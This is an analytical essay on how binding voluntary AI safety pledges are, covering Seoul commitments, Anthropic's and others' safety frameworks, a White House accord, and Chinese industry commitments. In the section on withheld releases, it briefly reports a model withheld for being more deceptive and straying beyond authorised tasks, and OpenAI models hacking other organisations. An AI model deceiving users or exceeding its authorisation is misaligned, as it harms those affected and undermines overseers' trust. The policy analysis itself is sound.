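In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Abu Dhabi's G42 and TII, and one Chinese developer. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in February 2025. If a company couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", and the text makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue to do so.

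The other terms are looser. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It can withhold evidence from the public to protect commercial secrets, though it should share more with governments. It can change its approach if it explains why, and it faces no penalty for breaking its pledge. A company could define its thresholds by comparison with rivals' models, since the text lets it consider "other relevant risk factors". It might then have no duty to stop once a rival had released an equally dangerous model.

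Mistral signed but has not published a framework, almost 22 months after the deadline. In Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said its customers can build their own controls because its models have open weights. That may justify a different kind of framework, but Mistral had promised to publish one.

The companies' earlier record was also poor. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of four developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to six months earlier. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul promises but said governments would have to back them with regulation.

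### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

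Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, it writes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In their place it has competitor-contingent clauses, terms that let a developer relax a safety pledge if rivals do not keep a similar one. These clauses apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. They require a delay in two situations:

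- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument. It must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

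More likely, Anthropic has several close rivals and at least one can't show that its model is safe. The clauses don't require any delay then, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when they don't apply. Having more rivals also makes the second situation less likely. If each rival independently had an 80% chance of providing strong evidence, Anthropic would have evidence for all of them 80% of the time with one rival, 41% with four and 21% with seven. The pledge therefore gets weaker as the market becomes more crowded, even if Anthropic's intentions stay the same.

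Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the company has done enough. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important evidence. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. None of the other American frameworks is known to guarantee as good a check.

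But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the only notice it must give the public is to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened oversight, such as the one in April that gave the trust the power to demand an outside review.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the old pledge was ever binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It accepts that people could easily have got a different impression. A critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Both accounts may be accurate, since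 employees can believe in a promise more firmly than its wording justifies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's pledges.

### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

The new terms were soon tested. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If a normal year's improvements are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power, a year at twice that rate is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), because it contains two years' progress.

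Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. This was more cautious than waiting for proof, because benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. But the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

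The policy doesn't require a pause at this threshold. It commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, systematic alignment checks of its models, and logs of all critical development work, with AI searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It also calls for Anthropic's internal search for jailbreaks to outperform its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this for its biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early, though it assessed the result itself. These measures are real safety investments, but Anthropic could carry out all of them without slowing its research.

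It isn't clear whether the clauses that depend on competitors apply yet. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Even if the next model meets it, OpenAI is probably too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a lead. The 2024 policy would have required adequate safeguards before the company went further, but it defined the threshold differently, so the same facts might not have triggered that requirement.

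Anthropic had also revised the definition in July. Under the new wording, AI tools could be speeding up research dramatically without meeting the threshold, as long as other factors kept the overall rate of progress from rising. The company reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This is sensible, but a developer that can redefine its trigger shortly before reaching it has a lot of control over what it has promised.

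### The other American frameworks

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model that still posed a high risk after safeguards, and from further developing one that posed a critical risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added that the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

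The conditions are useful, especially the public announcement, but the test of overall risk has a weakness. Once one dangerous model is available, a second may add only a little danger, and a third even less. Every developer could honestly conclude that its own change made no meaningful difference to overall risk while the industry's safeguards got steadily worse.

OpenAI also faced a test of its pledge in 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had criticized the company for not working out how to respond to critical capabilities. When OpenAI could not rule out such capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, it tightened security, added safeguards and released the model within four weeks. The threshold for critical capabilities seems to have changed what the company did, but its own leaders decided when it had done enough.

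Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or taking other precautions, if a model neared a dangerous level before its safeguards were ready. By 2025 the company had added that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. But the promise covered only a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so it could cease to apply if a rival had an equally capable model. xAI's 2025 framework set an unusually clear limit, that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with weapons. But the Future of Life Institute found that the framework does not tie a breach of this limit to a release decision.

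The table applies the five questions to these pledges. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks, which the companies may since have changed.

| Pledge | Trigger | Required response | Who decides | Who can check | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Thresholds each company sets | Don't develop or deploy | The company | Governments, if the company shares evidence | Explain a change of approach |
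| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Safety programme; delay only in two situations | Chief executive and a senior officer, sometimes the board and trust | Outside reviewers, compulsory in some cases | A close rival without proven safeguards |
| OpenAI | High or critical capability | Safeguards before release or further development | Company leaders | Testers the company chooses | A rival's unsafe release |
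| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Safeguards suited to the level | Company leaders | Testers the company chooses | Rivals not adopting similar safeguards |
| Meta | Model would "uniquely enable" an attack | Stop development if the risk is critical | Company leaders | Testers the company chooses | A rival with an equally capable model |
| xAI | Numerical test limits | No clear link to release | Company leaders | Anyone, but only for published results | No firm duty to escape |

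The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai get a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral get an F. On the usual American scale, the five companies that now count as hybrids average 1.3 points and the four competitive private companies average 1.2, so the average grades barely differ between the two structures.

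In the same edition, the Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", and that some of them cited their competitors. Its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". xAI may be missing from the list because it had no firm pause pledge to weaken. All four companies were competing as private developers when they made these changes, which fits the prediction that rivalry weakens commitments.

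Legal liability may also lead developers to weaken the wording of their pledges. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. The threat of a fine makes a clear promise more credible, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to replace "will" with "may".

### Whether stopping alone would help

The companies' main defence is that a developer that stopped alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic argues in its policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive asked TIME what sense it made to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic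 no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

These statements are fairly direct evidence that competition led a developer to promise less. But the developer also has a reason to blame its rivals, since that sounds better than admitting it wants more revenue.

The strength of the defence depends on how much less careful the rivals are. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of being first to build a very powerful system, and that its system would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time. A pause would halve both figures, to 25% and 5%. If the rivals' systems would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, the pause raises the total risk from 15% to 16.25%. If the rivals' figure is 12%, the pause lowers the total risk from 11% to 10.25%. The total risk is the same with or without the pause when the rivals' figure is 15%,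 so in this example the defence works only if the rivals' systems are at least one and a half times as dangerous as the developer's would be without a pause.

Such a gap is hard to find among the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, and their framework grades are close. They can't all be the most careful, though each can say that a pause would help less careful rivals. The argument is stronger against xAI or Chinese developers, whose grades are much lower. But AISI found that two leading Chinese models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier, so a pause of a few weeks would be unlikely to give a Chinese company the lead.

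The length of a pause also matters. OpenAI halted some of its frontier training for two weeks in August 2026, yet it released Astra in September and a successor in November. A pause until researchers solved alignment could last years, and a company might well lose its position. Anthropic could have replaced its open-ended pledge with a promise to stop for, say, four weeks at each threshold, but it chose clauses that may never require a delay. It also acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

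The calculation leaves out how rivals might respond. If they slowed down too, a pause would do more good than in the example. In Gan's model of a three-lab race, where all the labs are equally careful, restraint by one lab achieves about 27% of the benefit of a common rule.

### The calls for pacing

The companies that dropped their pause pledges now say they want the industry to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government and that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. *AI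 leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes leaders of several of the largest companies joining the call.

The conditions matter more than the number of supporters. In a follow-up essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out the three steps he had proposed:

- Companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.
- Democratic governments and industry work together to control the pace of AI.
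- The United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

The only step Anthropic committed to unilaterally was giving outside evaluators permanent access. The other steps need governments or rivals to act. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the pledge on the day of the first essay, and the company has since begun working with the evaluators. Their access could make a slowdown easier to verify, but it doesn't slow development.

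Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That would be a drastic step, and the promise makes no exception for what competitors do, but Anthropic itself judges whether the condition has been met.

His November essay goes further and proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Yet Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic won't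 slow down on its own.

The race models show that a developer isn't necessarily hypocritical if it moves fast while asking for rules that would slow all developers down. But it risks little by asking while no such rule is close to passing. Anthropic's lobbying will be better evidence of its sincerity once Congress considers a specific bill, because supporting a strict one could hurt its own interests.

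Amodei argues more broadly that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Embedded evaluators may be an example, since he notes that the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. Pause pledges, however, became weaker. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made some of their safeguards depend on competitors by April 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its own pledge ten months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company leading the race to the top also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

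### The White House accord

Seventeen days after his first essay, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Mascellino reports that the controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

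The accord's main strength is that it provides for two independent checks, while the Seoul commitments guarantee none. However, it never requires a company to stop, as the Seoul commitments do in an extreme case. It has no danger threshold, and its main remedy is to fix the problems that the checks find. It also carries no penalties, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only its reputation and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may be a real but unpredictable threat to companies that depend on the government's goodwill.

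The accord also places no limit on speed, so a company could pass every audit while doubling its rate of progress. Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold six weeks after signing. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu, while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text allows that its measures may become law.

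How well the board committee works will depend partly on who owns the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Directors who owe their seats to the person running the company may find it hard to overrule him. An accord that sets the same terms for all signatories could therefore produce different levels of oversight.

The regular meetings may be the most useful part. Anthropic's clauses require strong evidence about its rivals' precautions, and the companies could use the meetings to agree on what counts as strong evidence. An agreement to slow down would be harder to reach, because without government approval it might break competition law.

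### Releases that companies held back

A delayed release is better evidence of commitment than a signature because the company can lose sales by waiting. OpenAI's record is mixed. Basu relays a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings from inside the company. Ignoring a warning isn't always reckless, since managers at any large company receive some that turn out to be wrong. But OpenAI's models hacked other organisations months later, and no outside body seems to have been able to make the executives listen.

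A day earlier, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported a more cautious decision by OpenAI, which had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

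Holding the model back was costly for a company in close competition, and no published rule appears to have required it. But the cost was limited because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision also came after the hacking incidents, when another failure would have been especially damaging. Customers would have disliked an agent that deceived them or exceeded its instructions, so the company had commercial reasons to hold it back. The decision is better evidence that OpenAI will delay an unreliable product than that it would withhold a reliable one that endangered other people.

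Altman also said that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu writes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. With that much private money available, the delay may have done the company little harm.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is stronger evidence of concern for outsiders. In April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their software before attackers did. Many customers would have paid for the model's hacking skill, and most of the potential victims were not customers. But Anthropic gained publicity and closer ties with large companies, and scarce chips might have limited its sales anyway, so the net cost is unknown.

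Anthropic made this choice less than two months after it dropped its pause pledge and about two months before the US government restricted any of its models. Someone who had read only the new policy in March would have had little reason to expect the choice.

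## Judging Chinese industry commitments

Each large American developer wrote its own safety framework, while most leading Chinese developers signed a common text. Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) on 24 December. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research academy, drafted the commitments. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the alliance as an industry body with close ties to the academy. Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had taken on AI safety.

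The signatories included most of the country's important developers:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which belongs to ByteDance;
- the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm;
- the security company 360;
- China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary, both state-owned.

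State-owned companies and their private competitors therefore made identical promises. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories.

### The six promises

The table sets each commitment beside the closest promise in the Seoul text of May 2024.

| Chinese commitment | What a company promises | Closest Seoul promise | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety teams and risk management | Name a responsible leader, set "realistic" risk baselines, and take suitable precautions with open models | Assign staff and resources, and set thresholds for intolerable risk | Crossing a baseline has no stated consequence |
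| 2. Model testing | Have experts attack a model before each release or update to find its weaknesses | Assess risks before training and release, considering outside tests | No mention of outside testers; priority for uses such as health care and finance |
| 3. Data security | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it | No close equivalent | The Chinese text goes further |
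| 4. Infrastructure security | Run regular simulated attacks and plan for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights | Wider coverage, but no mention of weights |
| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Much the same, plus a published safety framework | No duty to publish a framework |
| 6. Frontier research | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots | Invest in research on the risks of frontier models | Similar aims |

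Some of the wording in the Chinese and Seoul commitments is identical. Singer (2025) concludes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese text directly. The Seoul organisers had approached Chinese companies before their summit, but only Zhipu signed. Singer suggests that a policy idea lasts longer in China if its supporters can trace it to Chinese roots, which would explain why CAICT wrote a new document instead of encouraging companies to join the existing one.

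The Chinese text leaves out the strongest part of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above a threshold. If a Seoul signatory with a sensible threshold found that its new model gave useful help to someone making a biological weapon, and couldn't fix the problem, it would have to withhold the model. A company bound only by the Chinese commitments could release the same model once it had a safety team, had tested the model and had publicly warned of the risk.

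According to Singer, the government wanted AI to strengthen the economy and was wary of seeming to overregulate after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, so red lines might have looked too restrictive. The commitments have no trigger and therefore require no response. They also have no competitor-contingent clause, but a company would need one only if the commitments could require it to stop.

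### What the companies reported

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams, test datasets and other measures by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile good practices. Concordia AI says CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

Eighteen companies published 43 practices in July 2025, according to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance. That is about 2.4 per company for six commitments. If each practice addressed one commitment, the companies would have needed at least 108 for every company to cover all six. CAICT describes the 43 as typical examples, so the companies may have done more than they published, but they also had a strong incentive to choose their best work.

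The same report hints that Chinese companies' safety work is concentrated on ordinary compliance rather than frontier risks. To illustrate ordinary compliance, CAICT describes Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. It also mentions China Mobile's internal guidance on AI risks and a Tencent tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for vulnerabilities. But it uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to illustrate how a company can set limits on frontier risks. CAICT may have picked the best-known example, but its report is explicitly based on Chinese industry practice, so a good Chinese example would have suited it better.

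A company can have a safety team that has little influence. CAICT observes that large companies usually put AI safety staff in one business department, where they struggle to coordinate technical, legal and research teams across the group. A company could keep its first commitment by creating a safety team without giving it the power to delay a product.

CAICT also recommends using tests and outside partners to verify companies' disclosures in future, so it seems that nobody had systematically checked the 43 practices. The number of signatories had grown to 22 by January 2026, but no second round of company reports appears to have followed by December. Even so, companies have more reason to keep a pledge when a body sets a deadline and publishes their answers than when there is only a signing ceremony.

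### The second set of commitments

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT led the launch of a longer text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. In its announcement, CAICT described the framework as an initiative by members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It has seven commitments instead of six, and the added one covers international cooperation, public education and training.

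The sixth commitment also changed. Companies now commit to assessing how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to preventing misuse in high-risk situations. This is closer to the Seoul text's focus on severe harm. But the revised commitment no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which was the closest the 2024 text came to addressing the danger of losing control of a model. The new framework still has no thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model.

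Observers disagree about whether companies were supposed to sign it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round. Others argue that companies couldn't have signed the document yet because it was a plan for the alliance's future work, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

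Each account is partly right. The framework reads like a pledge because its sponsors promise to treat it as a "code of conduct". But the published version names no company signatories, and the sponsors are mostly universities and research bodies. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice, but did not name them. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it refused to sign, and the framework is equally weak evidence that any company took on new obligations.

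CnAISDA has little power over developers. It launched in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its founding members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions. Some of its members test models, but the association doesn't. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that the association had no budget or dedicated staff of its own, though an official at China's economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it.

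The network structure meant that the government did not have to choose between rival institutions, but also that no single body became responsible for checking frontier models. In its founding document, the association called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten humanity, yet the commitments its members launched five months later contain none. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association largely to gain a role in global discussions, which would help explain the omission.

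### Safety frameworks in China and the Gulf

The clearest broken promise was to publish safety frameworks, though only some Chinese companies made it. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit that was the deadline for publishing, MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined. Later that year, AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

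The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index found no published framework at Z.ai, two years after the company signed the Seoul commitments. The Index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI, but neither seems to have published a framework since signing. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek haven't published one either, but they never signed at Seoul and the Chinese commitments don't require one, so they have disclosed poorly without breaking a commitment. Z.ai's failure isn't distinctively Chinese, since Mistral missed the same deadline and isn't guided by a Chinese ministry.

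Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, at about the same time as the new commitments. These companies haven't published a comparable framework. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits. The framework calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release for models in the yellow zone, and for suspending development or deployment of models in the red zone.

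The laboratory also took part in launching the CnAISDA commitments, so their organisers had its stopping rule as an example. They probably left out such a rule because they didn't want to impose one on companies or doubted that companies would agree. The laboratory has few customers, so it had less to lose than companies would by adopting one. It also decides how to apply its own rule, and its first tests put no model in the red zone, so nobody has yet seen whether it would stop.

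G42, the state-linked company in Abu Dhabi, published a framework in February 2025 that initially covers biological threats and cyberattacks and requires stronger protections as a model becomes more capable. If G42 can't provide the necessary security, it must pause development of the model. As written, this commitment is firmer than anything the Chinese companies have promised.

But state direction alone doesn't explain why G42 published a framework. Abu Dhabi's government also directs the Technology Innovation Institute, which signed the Seoul commitments but doesn't appear to have published one. A more likely explanation is that G42 had more need to reassure foreigners, because it had taken money from Microsoft and wanted advanced American chips, whose export the US government controls. If so, G42 published its framework partly to get access to capital and computing power, and a private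 company in the same position might have published one too.

### A common minimum or a reason to wait

A ministry think tank's involvement could raise safety standards by giving competitors a common minimum. Suppose thorough testing costs a company 5 million yuan, and a company that tests alone also loses 20 million yuan in sales to rivals that launch first. A company that values the testing at 10 million yuan won't do it alone, but it would accept a rule that made its rivals test too, because its cost would then be only 5 million.

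The alliance's record gives companies some reason to take its pledges seriously. According to Singer, CAICT officials led working groups in 2019 and 2020 that produced an earlier industry pledge, and this work became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects the new commitments to become law may start complying early. But a shared minimum standard works only if each company believes its rivals are meeting it, and CAICT has so far relied on companies' own reports.

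The alternative is that companies learn to do only what officials ask. The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for this, and advises all three to stop deferring to regulation and start doing their own safety research. It warns that relying entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced AI. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), observers at the July conference in Shanghai similarly report that Chinese laboratories treat safety as compliance, while regulators concentrate on content. They add that a shortage of computing power limits testing, so passivity may not be the only reason testing is limited.

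The Index's grades offer a rough way to compare the two explanations. Chinese regulators give companies detailed instructions about everyday harms and few about catastrophic ones. If companies mostly follow instructions, they should do relatively well on the first and badly on the second. On the usual American scale, the average grades are:

| Part of the Index | Three Chinese companies | Six other companies |
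|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 1.5 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 0.6 |

The three Chinese companies score slightly higher than the others on Current Harms but get an F in the other two parts, which fits the pattern. The comparison is limited because it includes only three Chinese companies, Current Harms also covers subjects such as military use, and the grades may not reflect unpublished tests.

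Meta, xAI and Mistral also got an F for Existential Safety, so companies can fail to act for reasons other than waiting for the government. Without a state think tank to convene them, the Chinese companies might have done just as little about catastrophic risks and less about everyday harms. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Official guidance may have raised standards on the subjects it covers without encouraging companies to go beyond them.

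Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report linked to CAICT that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. If companies follow official guidance closely, that change could influence them more than another voluntary pledge would.

### Rivalry and restraint among Chinese developers

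The commitments haven't removed competitive pressure. In the same month that the eighteen companies reported their safety practices, Chinese developers released many major model updates. *China's AI firms roll out DeepSeek rivals in open-source drive* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, described the developers as "racing with unabated fervor" and presented the race as proof of a healthy industry. A government that wants this competition is unlikely to ask CAICT to slow it.

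Cybersecurity in 2026 is a better test, because safety conflicted with a selling point. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead with models trained for cyber work, while some American ones were slowing releases over security risks. Z.ai advertised the defensive benefits of its new model, GLM-5.3, and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 that it rated critical or high.

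Yet Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No known Chinese rule required it to wait. The delay is the best evidence so far that a Chinese signatory has acted on its promise to take precautions with open models. Delay matters more for open weights than for a model available only through its developer, because nobody can recall open weights once they are released.

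The delay may not have cost Z.ai much. While a company withholds a model's weights, anyone who wants to use the model has to pay the company for access, so Z.ai could have had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety reason. There would be stronger evidence that safety motivated the company if it withheld a model altogether, or kept the weights private after a close rival had released equally dangerous ones.

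Other companies also took steps that autumn. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October that ByteDance had created a safety department and that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks. These changes came after the Index stopped collecting evidence in June, so its charge of "complete passivity" may be out of date for some companies. But none of these changes is a published rule for stopping, and most concern hacking, where the danger is easy to demonstrate and could quickly embarrass a company. Companies have shown less sign of voluntary restraint over the risk of losing control of AI.

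### From pledges towards a law

China's leaders talked about that danger more openly in 2026. In a July speech at the World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping made his first known public reference to AI "loss of control". Contributors to Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* doubted that this showed he was worried about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. In September the government issued a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which outlines principles for AI, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried Anthropic's researchers.

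Despite shared worries, Chinese companies still can't easily join an American-led slowdown. Amodei combined his September call for pacing with the argument that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states. On 14 September, the day the new Chinese framework came out, a foreign ministry spokesman responded with what *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) calls a sharp rebuke. Lim argues that Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards. A developer that depends on its government's approval would therefore take a risk by signing a foreign pledge, even if it agreed with the contents.

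Binding Chinese rules may therefore matter more than another international pledge. In March 2025 the committee that runs China's legislature between sessions promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. By July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was promising to speed up an AI law, according to that month's digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The commission repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin (2026) noted the next day that China still had no comprehensive national AI law.

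The plans include safety standards covering a system from development to deployment, which would go beyond the current system of registration before release. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press coverage, found no timetable. The alliance's pledges of 2019 and 2020 came two to four years before the regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes took effect in 2022 and 2023. With a similar gap, binding versions of the 2024 commitments would take effect between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

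Until then, the prospect of a law gives companies reasons both to act and to wait. A company that builds a strong testing team now will find it easier to comply later, and may influence what the rules require. But it could spend heavily on methods that don't count towards the final standards, while its rivals save money by waiting until the requirements are clear. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing draft standards for frontier testing early.

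The contents of the law will matter as much as its date. If it only made the 2024 commitments compulsory, every developer would need a safety team and would have to test its models, but could still legally release a model that failed. To prevent that, the law would need a threshold, a required response when a model crosses it, and a regulator able to check both. The Shanghai laboratory's framework already contains the first two.

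## Separating structure from other causes

Existing differences in how much AI developers do for safety are hard to attribute to industrial structure. Companies with different structures also have different models, incomes and founders and operate under different laws, and any of these could affect their safety efforts. For example, a national AI law applies to every developer in the country, regardless of ownership. If Chinese developers took more care after such a law, their industrial structure would not be the reason.

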